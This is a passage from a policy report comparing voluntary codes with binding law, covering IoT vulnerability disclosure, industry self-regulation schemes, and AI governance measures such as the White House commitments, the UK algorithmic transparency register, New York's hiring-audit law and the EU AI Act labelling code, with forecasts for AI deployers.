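Researchers can measure the second of these without asking the company, by checking whether it has a public page telling security researchers how to report a flaw (a vulnerability disclosure policy). The consultancy Copper Horse has looked for these pages every year on behalf of the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (IoT Security Foundation, 2024) calls the page a very basic sign of whether a company takes product security seriously.

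Uptake was low and rose slowly. According to *IoT Security Foundation survey highlights lack of vulnerability reporting* (2020), 286 of 330 makers had no vulnerability disclosure policy about 17 months after the code appeared, and many of the rest had weakened theirs. The Internet of All Things, a news site, reported the 2021 figure, and Rowe reported the 2024 figure in *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*. The latest count, in the IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026), found that 199 of 491 makers had a policy, according to Hiverlab's summary.

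| Report published | Makers with a disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13.3% |
| November 2021 | 21.6% |
| November 2024 | 35.6% |
| January 2026 | 40.5% |

The British government had meanwhile decided that a voluntary code was not enough, and by early 2020 it had announced plans for a law. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reports that the IoT Security Foundation's researchers already thought compulsory reporting channels were inevitable. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect in April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. Regulators can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

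The table shows no jump after the law began. The share rose by about 4.7 points a year from 2021 to 2024 and by 4.9 points in the latest report. The survey covers makers worldwide, many of which may not sell in Britain, so it could miss a sharp rise among those that do. The list of companies has also grown by half since 2020, and the newcomers may be less careful. At the recent pace, the remaining 59% would take until about 2038 to comply. IoT Insider reports that Copper Horse forecasts full coverage around 2040 if governments do not intervene. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, should bring that date forward.

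A contact page shows only that a firm will receive a report. IoT Insider notes that companies vary widely in how efficiently they respond, and a device may remain unsafe if nobody reads the reports.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, the basic security certificate that some British government contracts require, covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on access, and protection against malicious software. For the lower level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test.

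Few firms take part in Cyber Essentials, the UK government's voluntary cyber security certification scheme. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, only 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme, ten years after it began.

The government's preferred evidence that the scheme works is that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. The controls do block common attacks, but this figure compares organisations that chose the controls with others that did not, and those that chose them may already have been more careful. The controls would account for an 84% cut in claims if the careful organisations would have made half as many claims as the others anyway, but only a 20% cut if they would have made 90% fewer. No one can tell which estimate is closer without a matched comparison group.

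### The case for voluntary codes

A government can publish a code much faster than it can pass and enforce a law. British device makers had a clear list of security priorities five and a half years before the corresponding duties took effect. By autumn 2021, about a fifth of the makers surveyed worldwide had a disclosure policy, and some of them probably adopted it because of the code.

Codes also let firms learn from each other. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year at which members could compare methods. Nash and Howard studied 16 facilities and found, according to King and Lenox, that Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme, and that information flowed more easily among them. Like the employers who could use OSHA's advice, these were not the firms that needed help most.

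A voluntary code can serve as a draft for later law, because it shows legislators which requirements firms can meet and which are too vague to enforce. Britain made three of its 13 guidelines for smart devices legal duties and left the others voluntary. Australia similarly introduced a voluntary code in 2020 and binding rules for smart devices in March 2026. Phillips estimated in 2006 that laws covered 75% of the original activities in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The code did not necessarily cause this increase, since the Bhopal disaster had alarmed legislators as well as companies.

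A voluntary code can also delay a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Michael Givel, who used confidential documents from the chemical association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. King and Lenox point out that an association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of the industry without reducing its pollution. A fishing cooperative cannot protect its members this way, because they go hungry if the fish run out.

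### What the better programmes had in common

American nuclear power offers the strongest contrast with Responsible Care. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in depth, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind the institute. The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

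| Programme | Outside checking | Penalty for members who shirk | Law in the background | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | Inspections, with the regulator behind them | Referral to the regulator | Strong | A few companies | Lower accident risk, on Rees's account |
| ISO 14001 in the US | Yearly audits | Weak | Strong for air pollution | Open to all | Modest gains |
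| Responsible Care before 2002 | None required | Expulsion, never used | Moderate | 130 to 160 firms | No better on emissions, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of the management system | Expulsion | Most of the code now law | Similar | No detectable change |
| UK device code | A yearly count by outsiders | None | Law announced by 2020, in force from 2024 | Hundreds of makers | 13% to 36% with a policy by 2024 |

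Outside checking seems necessary, but the reform of Responsible Care shows that it isn't enough. What the outsiders check also matters. The nuclear inspectors looked at how plants ran, while the chemical auditors looked at management systems.

A trade association is badly placed to punish the firms that fund it. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if the minority who free ride are forced to. That pressure usually has to come from a regulator or a customer.

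Firms can be punished under existing law for breaking its rules, and the threat of new law means the whole industry would be worse off if a voluntary code failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms cut their pollution, even though others free ride, because they would lose more under a stricter law. This only works if the threat is believable, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that steady inspection is a more effective threat than a demand that firms sign a code.

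In a small group, each company loses more by free riding and is easier to catch. With two equal companies in the invented example, each would recover $1.5 million from spending $1 million, so both would clean up without any rule. ISO 14001 seems to be an exception, since about 50,000 sites worldwide were certified by 2003. Potoski and Prakash explain this by treating it as a club whose badge benefits only the sites that pay for it and pass the audit, so the size of the group matters less. Size matters a great deal when every firm in an industry shares one reputation, because each firm then gains from its competitors' efforts even if it makes none.

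## Have organisations kept AI promises that outsiders could check?

Copper Horse could count disclosure policies for smart devices because anyone can check a company's website. Similar evidence exists for a few AI promises. AI companies made public commitments to the White House in 2023, British public bodies list their algorithms on a register, New York employers post audits of their hiring tools, and organisations file reports under a G7 code. In these cases, outsiders can check at least the paperwork without relying on managers' ratings of their own firms.

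### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories were mostly developers, and their promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and can't do.

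Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company scored zero on any indicator for which it had published no evidence. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

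The 16 companies scored an average of 53% on their AI commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Leading developers may take the commitments more seriously, but they also employ more people to write safety documents, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

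Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and gives it full marks in the score table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point. Their silence is understandable, because detailed descriptions of security measures can help attackers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

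Companies scored an average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse because rewards work only if researchers know about them.

The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is misleading because only eight of the companies made models that produce either. The rest passed because they had nothing to mark. Four of the 30 indicators concern such marking, so a company without these models got 13 points out of 100 automatically. Wang and colleagues seem to have made no similar allowance for weight security, although they note that some signatories largely don't develop models.

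The researchers could also check the companies' own claims against public documents. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting flaws, but the scheme did not say that it covered AI. If a survey had asked whether they had kept these promises, both companies could have answered "yes" in good faith.

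The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show which actions they took only because of the commitments.

### What reaches the deployer

The White House asked essentially the same things of every signatory, whether it built models, sold software based on them or did both. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment name the part of the supply chain it applies to. They cite later White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

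The National AI Centre tells the insurance broker to ask its supplier for proof of testing, but the chatbot vendor can pass on only what the developer discloses and the results of its own tests. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, but only five published safety evaluations. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or appropriate uses, which the broker would most want to know before letting a chatbot answer questions about floods. The companies have released many models since 2024, so these individual scores are out of date.

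### A British register before and after it became compulsory

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that British public bodies, most of them deployers, fill in to describe an algorithmic tool and why they use it. The government published the standard in November 2021 and at first left its use voluntary. The first six records came from pilot projects in 2022, according to OPSI, the OECD's site on public-sector innovation.

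In February 2024 the UK government said it would require all departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Seven records existed by then, according to Whittaker's *How is AI being used in UK government?*. The following month, Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) complained that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions had never submitted one.

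| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 7 |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

The January figure comes from the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), and the May figure from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A minister gave the July figure in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The latest figure comes from the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*.

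While the standard was voluntary, public bodies published about one record every four months. In the 26 months after the announcement, they published between four and five a month. The growth of AI in government can't explain an increase that large.

The announcement alone did little. Only two records appeared in the next ten months. In November 2024 the *Guardian* reported on the lack of records, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent". Fourteen records followed in December. Meanwhile, officials were working through departments in phases, asking each to list every tool covered by the requirement and then write a record for it. The press coverage, a parliamentary inquiry and the officials' work overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

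The requirement to publish records of algorithmic tools is government policy, not law. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, note that no regulator reviews the records and that departments face no penalty for leaving one out. But a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that a team asking for money for a relevant tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The team therefore depends on the people who issued the guidance for its funding.

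### What the register leaves out

Nobody knows how many records there should be. The same minister said that no single reporting system counts the AI tools in use across government. Departments met a target to publish records of their tools by the end of 2025, but it covered only tools they had identified by March of that year and excluded the public bodies attached to them. Departments also decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to need a record.

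Important tools may therefore be missing from the register. British civil society groups have identified many high-risk systems that are not on it, according to ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*. The tools that are listed vary a lot in importance. In the December 2024 batch, the Home Office described a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity, while the Department for Work and Pensions described a pension calculator.

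The register is still a useful check on what organisations say about their own compliance. Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reports that 8 of 32 public bodies told the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, that they always or usually complied with the standard. The register then held seven records, so at least one of the eight had published nothing. That body may have had no tool that needed a record, but an auditor could ask whether it did.

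Ministers' statements can be checked in the same way. In July 2025, one minister told Parliament that there were over 70 records, but in November another said "over 36", according to Parallel Parliament. The second figure may have come from the government's May account, which listed 36 recent additions.

Australia's federal agencies must publish AI statements too, but there is no central register of them and no penalty for failing to publish one, according to an article republished by Switzer. Researchers who couldn't find an agency's statement therefore couldn't rule out that it was somewhere on the agency's website.

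Outsiders have started to record how these statements change. APS AI Tracker's *Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority* shows that the authority, which manages the reef's marine park, dropped its pledge to update its statement at least once a year. In the same revision, it promised to watch for AI features built into commercial software. The page changed again about a year later, so the authority may still be updating the statement annually. An AI model writes the tracker's summaries, and ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, which describes this kind of project, lists redesigned websites and blocked downloads as sources of error.

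### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 is binding, unlike the other schemes here, and it applies directly to deployers. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses an automated tool to assess candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

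New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*), and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. A company whose recruiters look at every score can conclude that the software merely helps them, and so not commission an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This looks like mass disobedience, but an employer that posted nothing may have had no tool that the law covers. If *N* is the number of employers checked, *A* the number that posted an audit and *u* the share using a covered tool, the share of covered employers that complied is

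*A* / (*N* × *u*)

If 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 92% of those complied. If 20% used one, 23% of those complied, and if 60% did, 8% complied. Nobody outside the companies knew the actual share, so the researchers could not say how many had broken the law.

The published audits probably showed better results than a full set would have. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. An employer with a worse result could have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply.

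In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city department responsible had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This gap suggests that the usefulness of public evidence depends on who examines it.

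The department that enforces New York City's Local Law 144 struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints were unlikely to reveal these cases, because applicants often didn't know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little checking on its own initiative and has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

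### The G7 reporting form

In 2023 the G7 governments, through the Hiroshima AI Process, agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs a voluntary scheme in which organisations report how they apply the code. Its first analysis of the reports, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, mostly technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and several large Japanese firms. Because so few organisations worldwide take part, readers can infer almost nothing about a company's conduct from its absence.

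In the second version of the form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents say whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and may choose more than one role. The form marks which questions suit each role, a distinction Wang and colleagues wanted in the White House commitments. Seven of the first 11 main questions are recommended for deployers. The form also has questions about AI agents, and at least one option must have been added in this version, because it comes from a commitment linked to the 2026 AI summit in India.

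One question, aimed mainly at developers, is whether an organisation can receive and share incident reports. Aiming it at developers is odd, since a deployer often sees the harm first. The broker's staff, for example, will hear about a wrong answer on flood cover long before the model's developer does. Another question, for deployers, does cover how they use incident reports after launch.

Most of the form consists of tick-boxes and descriptions that readers can't verify, though attaching respondents' names to their answers probably discourages outright invention. A few questions ask for public links, which anyone can open, such as a link to the page where outsiders can report a problem.

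### When silence is evidence

A missing document means most when outsiders know that it is due and the organisation has no good reason to withhold it.

| Missing document | Do outsiders know it is due? | Possible innocent reason | What its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smart-device maker's page for reporting flaws | Yes | Hardly any | The maker has not followed the guideline |
| A model's known limitations | Yes | Few | Buyers lack information, even if the developer has it |
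| Security measures for model weights | Yes, if the company builds models | Details could help a thief | Very little |
| A British record for an algorithmic tool | Only if they learn of the tool some other way | An exemption | A likely breach, once someone finds the tool |
| A New York bias audit | Rarely | The employer uses no covered tool | Nothing by itself |

Governments can make silence more informative by requiring a nil return, a signed statement that an organisation has nothing to report. New York could require every large employer to post either an audit or a statement that it uses no covered tool. Writing the statement would take almost no effort, but a rejected applicant or a former recruiter could prove it false. The reef authority's statement that it does not currently deploy AI already works this way, because a single example would disprove it.

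## What does this predict for AI codes of practice?

In the cases so far, organisations generally did more in response to guidance when somebody could check their conduct and they had something to lose. AI codes should therefore have much more effect when a law backs them. As of December 2026, most advice for deployers has no legal backing, and the one EU code that covers deployers deals only with labelling.

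### The codes and their legal status

No regulator enforces Australia's six practices, and no AI statute gives credit to a firm that follows them. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's digital regulator published in January 2026, has the same status. It advises organisations that use AI agents to limit what each agent can do, keep people accountable for it, add technical controls and inform its users.

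In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six AI companies publicly promised to set up internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left room for later legislation. The accord creates no legal duties and applies to developers, not deployers.

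The EU has two codes that help a company show it is obeying the AI Act. The first, from 2025, is for developers of general-purpose models. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these developers' duties under the Act, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For developers that sign the code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

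The second is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which has a section for deployers. It supports two legal duties that took effect on 2 August. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

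A deployer that signs must mark this content with an EU icon or a similar label showing the letters "AI", placed where people will notice it without clicking. It must also document how it labels content, make the staff involved aware of the rules and correct mistakes that outsiders report with good evidence. The effort can be in proportion to the deployer's size.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw. A deployer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. Breaking the legal duties can bring a fine of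 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The AI Act also includes a duty on staff AI literacy, which legislators weakened in July 2026. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), developers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. The duty is binding, but it is vague enough that a small firm may treat it much like advice.

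| Text | Written for | Law behind it | What following it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's six practices | Deployers and developers | None specific to AI | No formal legal credit |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that use agents | None specific to AI | No formal legal credit |
| White House accord | Six developers | None | A kept promise |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developers | AI Act | A recognised way to show compliance |
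| EU labelling code | Developers and deployers | AI Act | A recognised way to show compliance |

### Six predictions

The percentages below are judgements of how likely each prediction is to hold.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 organisations will have signed the EU labelling code by the end of 2027 | 85% | The Commission's list reaches 1,000 |
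| Deployers responding to a code will write a policy before they begin recorded, regular checks of live systems | 80% | Dated files from a broad sample show that most began the checks first, or at the same time |
| No more than three of the six White House signatories will publish an outside auditor's findings by the end of 2027 | 65% | Four or more publish them |
| Vendors' default settings will decide whether most small firms' chatbots identify themselves as AI | 80% | A scan finds labels about as common on products shipped with the label off as on those shipped with it on |
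| Advisers, trade bodies, insurers and vendors will settle what pure advice means for most small firms | 60% | Most small firms' AI policies follow the official text or template more closely than anyone else's |
| Australia, Britain and Singapore will not make AI testing or monitoring compulsory for ordinary deployers by the end of 2028 | 85% | One of them does |

### Who signs

The labelling code had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the developers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both.

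About 190 organisations signed in the seven weeks between the code's publication in June and the end of July, just before the legal duties began. Only about 76 more signed over the next 16 weeks, or fewer than five a week. At that pace the total would be about 550 at the end of 2027, and doubling the pace would still leave it below 1,000. The rush of signatures before August fits the older evidence that firms pay attention when a law is close.

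Judging by the names on the list, deployers seem to sign when labelling is part of their business or when a signature helps them sell. Seven of the signatories are local offices of the advertising agency McCann, and seven more are offices of Universal Media. Dentsu, another advertising group, said in the press release announcing its signature that trust is the foundation of its work with clients. Others, such as AI & Partners and RuleBridge Advisory, seem from their names to sell advice. The list also includes large firms from other industries, such as Lufthansa and Iberdrola, and a Hungarian insurer.

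A short list of signatories does not prove that deployers are ignoring the law. The code is open only to organisations whose use of AI falls under the labelling duties, so a dentist who publishes no deepfakes would not be expected to sign. As with New York's hiring audits, nobody knows how many organisations the duties cover. Anyone may also use the EU icon without signing the code.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code for general-purpose models, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. One organisation has since joined and eight small ones have disappeared from it, perhaps because some of the eight had no model that the Act covers. Most of the biggest Western developers have signed, which fits Parrillo's finding that firms follow guidance when they expect to deal with the same regulator repeatedly. Meta is the main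 exception, although it has signed the developers' section of the labelling code.

### Policies before checks

British financial firms were far more likely to have an AI policy than ongoing monitoring, and in Australia AI committees spread while auditing did not. The main evidence against this prediction comes from American hospitals, where testing was about as common as committees. But most small deployers lack the analysts and patient records that hospitals can use for testing.

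Many small firms already read AI drafts before sending them, without a policy, and will presumably continue doing so. The prediction is about what a firm adds because of a code.

Under the labelling code, a deployer can show that it has a review policy more easily than it can show that a review took place. A deployer that relies on human review to avoid labelling its text needs a policy that names the person with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures involved, but it does not have to document individual reviews. This saves a busy publisher a lot of paperwork, but an authority that inspects the policy may be unable to tell whether anyone read a particular article.

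The White House accord is an early test among developers. The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will probably meet the deadline, since hiring an auditor is quick and not having one would be embarrassing. They seem less likely to publish the findings, which is riskier and not among the steps due by that date. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Confidence in the prediction about publication is only 65%, because a few of these companies already publish a lot about safety, and one company's published audit could push the others to follow.

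### What vendors' default settings can do

EU law already makes suppliers responsible for some disclosure of AI use. As Gao explains, a company that supplies a chatbot must design it to tell people they are dealing with AI. Suppliers of systems that generate content must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Under the labelling code, this usually means attaching signed data to the file and adding an invisible watermark.

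Visible labels are a weaker case. The code only encourages suppliers that sign it to give deployers tools for adding them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The firm gives the example of a retailer that uses bought-in AI to make a marketing campaign. If the supplier provides a labelling button, the retailer can comply in seconds. Otherwise, someone in the marketing team has to know the rule and add the icon by hand.

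The best evidence that small organisations leave settings alone is the German website experiment, in which few owners fixed their analytics setting unless somebody wrote to them. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on AI labels. In an invented example, 10,000 small firms buy the same chatbot. If the label is on by default and 5% switch it off, 9,500 chatbots carry it, compared with 1,000 if it is off by default and 10% switch it on. Based on the medical evidence, a printed guide would add about 400 labelled chatbots.

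Defaults can also save transcripts or pass certain questions to a person. But a vendor doesn't know which of the broker's policies exclude floods, so its defaults can't supply the right answers. Vendors also choose defaults that help them sell, and a chatbot that hands every difficult question to a person is harder to sell as a way to save staff time.

### Who decides what the words mean

Intermediaries have the most room to interpret guidance when it is purely advisory, because no regulator or court has to say what it means. American insurers and law firms helped to define "reasonable" security as multi-factor authentication, and an Australian checklist reduced ten guardrails to about seven.

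When a law backs a code, officials answer some of the questions themselves. Companies had worried that they might have to label everything they wrote with AI. According to *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI* (Grosereanu, 2026), the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 made clear that they do not. Intermediaries still have a role, because signatories and their trade associations may write more detailed practices for their own sector. Unlike consultants, who can't be required to publish their templates, they must publish these practices online, so outsiders can compare them with the code.

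This prediction is less certain because a body that issues only advice can compete with the intermediaries. If most small firms download the free templates from the National AI Centre, the centre itself will have settled much of what the guidance means, gaps included.

### When a code gives way to law

Governments have tended to turn the narrow, checkable parts of a code into law, as Britain did with its code for smart devices. Australia's new privacy duty likewise requires firms to disclose certain automated decisions but not to test the systems behind them.

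Legislators have recently retreated from broader duties on deployers. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The same package weakened the AI literacy duty but banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect. Testing and monitoring are the hardest practices to write into a rule that suits both a hairdresser and a hospital, so they are likely to be the last that the law requires.

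Voluntary promises can also outlast plans for a law. Wang and colleagues note that the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later, several of those companies signed another voluntary accord.

A disaster could quickly overturn this prediction. After Bhopal, American legislators acted before they knew whether the chemical industry's code would work. If a widely used chatbot caused deaths or ruined thousands of families, a government might make testing compulsory within a year or two. Most of the remaining 15% reflects that possibility.

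### The broker under three arrangements

If the code were only advice, the broker would probably have a chatbot that identifies itself as AI, because the vendor shipped it that way. The director would sign a policy based on a template. The operations manager would test the chatbot for an afternoon before launch and read transcripts for the first few weeks. There is perhaps a one in four chance that anyone would still be reading them a year later, and a higher chance if a customer had complained.

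A contract term would change the practices the customer specified in it. If the local council asked for an AI policy, the broker would supply one. If the council demanded proof of a full daily review, the broker might turn down the contract, because the review would cost more than the contract is worth. The broker would probably agree to a monthly test instead, in which an experienced broker marks the chatbot's answers to 50 new questions about cover. At three minutes an answer and A$60 an hour, the marking would cost about A$1,800 a year, plus the time to write the questions.

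Such a test would be a modest check. If 2% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a set of 50 questions would turn up no wrong answers more than a third of the time. Over a year, though, the 600 questions would turn up about 12, enough to show which topics the chatbot should no longer handle.

A code with legal effect might do surprisingly little. If the same broker were in Dublin, the vendor would have to build in the notice that customers are dealing with AI. The broker would have to support its staff's AI literacy, label a video in which an AI copy of the director's voice explained flood cover, and either label or review an AI-written article about flood warnings. A wrong answer to one customer would probably fall outside the labelling duties. From December 2027, some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's rights, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU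 AI Act Newsletter #115*. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers life and health insurance, which this broker does not sell.

A stronger law could give a deployer credit for reviewing its chatbot's answers, but the law's effect would depend on what counted as compliance. In the earlier invented example, wrong answers cost customers A$58,400 a year, and they recover a quarter of their losses from the broker. A next-day review costs A$21,900 and prevents A$46,800 of the losses.

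| What the law provides | Broker pays customers without a review | Broker pays customers with a review | Saving from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | A$14,600 | A$2,900 | A$11,700 |
| A review is a full defence | A$14,600 | Nothing | A$14,600 |
| A review is a full defence, and customers recover half their losses from a firm without one | A$29,200 | Nothing | A$29,200 |
| A written policy is a full defence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

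The review pays for itself only in the third case. A defence alone is worth too little because customers rarely recover enough for the broker to fear their claims. With the defence, the review pays for itself once customers can recover more than 37.5% of their losses from a firm that skips the review.

The last case is worse for customers than having no code. The broker writes a policy, skips the review and pays nobody, so customers bear the full A$58,400 instead of A$43,800. Edelman found American judges moving in this direction in employment discrimination cases. The EU has partly guarded against this by stating that following its labelling code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

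### Where older codes are a poor guide

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, had few members, who met often and shared a bad reputation. Organisations that deploy AI include airlines, dentists and town councils. They have no common association, and a broker's bad chatbot does little harm to a dentist's reputation. This gives them less reason to act together, so codes for deployers may achieve even less than Responsible Care did. Firms with poor practices also have less reason to use membership of a code to hide them.

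Trade associations could fill part of the gap within a single sector. A Belgian construction association and a Hungarian association of digital companies have both signed the labelling code. Insurance brokers, for example, have a shared reputation to protect and customers who ask similar questions, so they would be better placed than deployers as a whole to agree on a test.

AI guidance also changes much faster than the older codes did. The Australian government replaced its 2024 standard after 13 months, and the EU published its labelling code less than eight weeks before the duties began. Studies of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care followed firms for years under roughly the same rules, while an AI deployer may have to start again before it has finished adopting the guidance. Frequent changes favour large firms and paid advisers, who can keep up, and give small firms a reason to wait. But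 officials can also correct a bad rule quickly. User tests of the EU icon found people understood it better with a word such as "modified" beside the letters "AI", so the final designs include such words.

The greatest difference from older codes is that AI vendors can build safeguards into a product and send them to every customer at once, whereas a chemical association could not change its members' plants overnight. Older codes may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to the use of labels, logs and off switches, which need little from the deployer. They remain a reasonable guide to work that each deployer must do for itself, such as checking the AI's answers against the organisation's policies. Built-in safeguards can also fail after they leave the vendor. As Slaughter and May point out, it is unclear who would be liable if somebody stripped the markings from a deepfake and spread it online.

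### The same predictions, for and against voluntary codes

Defenders of voluntary codes could accept all six predictions. Their strongest argument is that the realistic alternative is often a late law with few people to enforce it. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about the single contact point for AI supervision that was due the previous August. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A small firm can use a free icon or template now, and about half of the labelling code's first signatories were small and recent companies. On this view, an improvement of a few points at almost no cost is worth having, and changes in vendors' defaults could bring much more.

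Critics could accept the same predictions and conclude that codes mostly reward firms for cheap, visible measures. An open letter that Uuk reports makes a related complaint, that developers' most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on their own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has also been lenient with signatories. The law firm Bristows reports that, in the first year of the general-purpose code, the Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Even labelling may prove hard to police, since experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warn of technical gaps and a lack of common standards.

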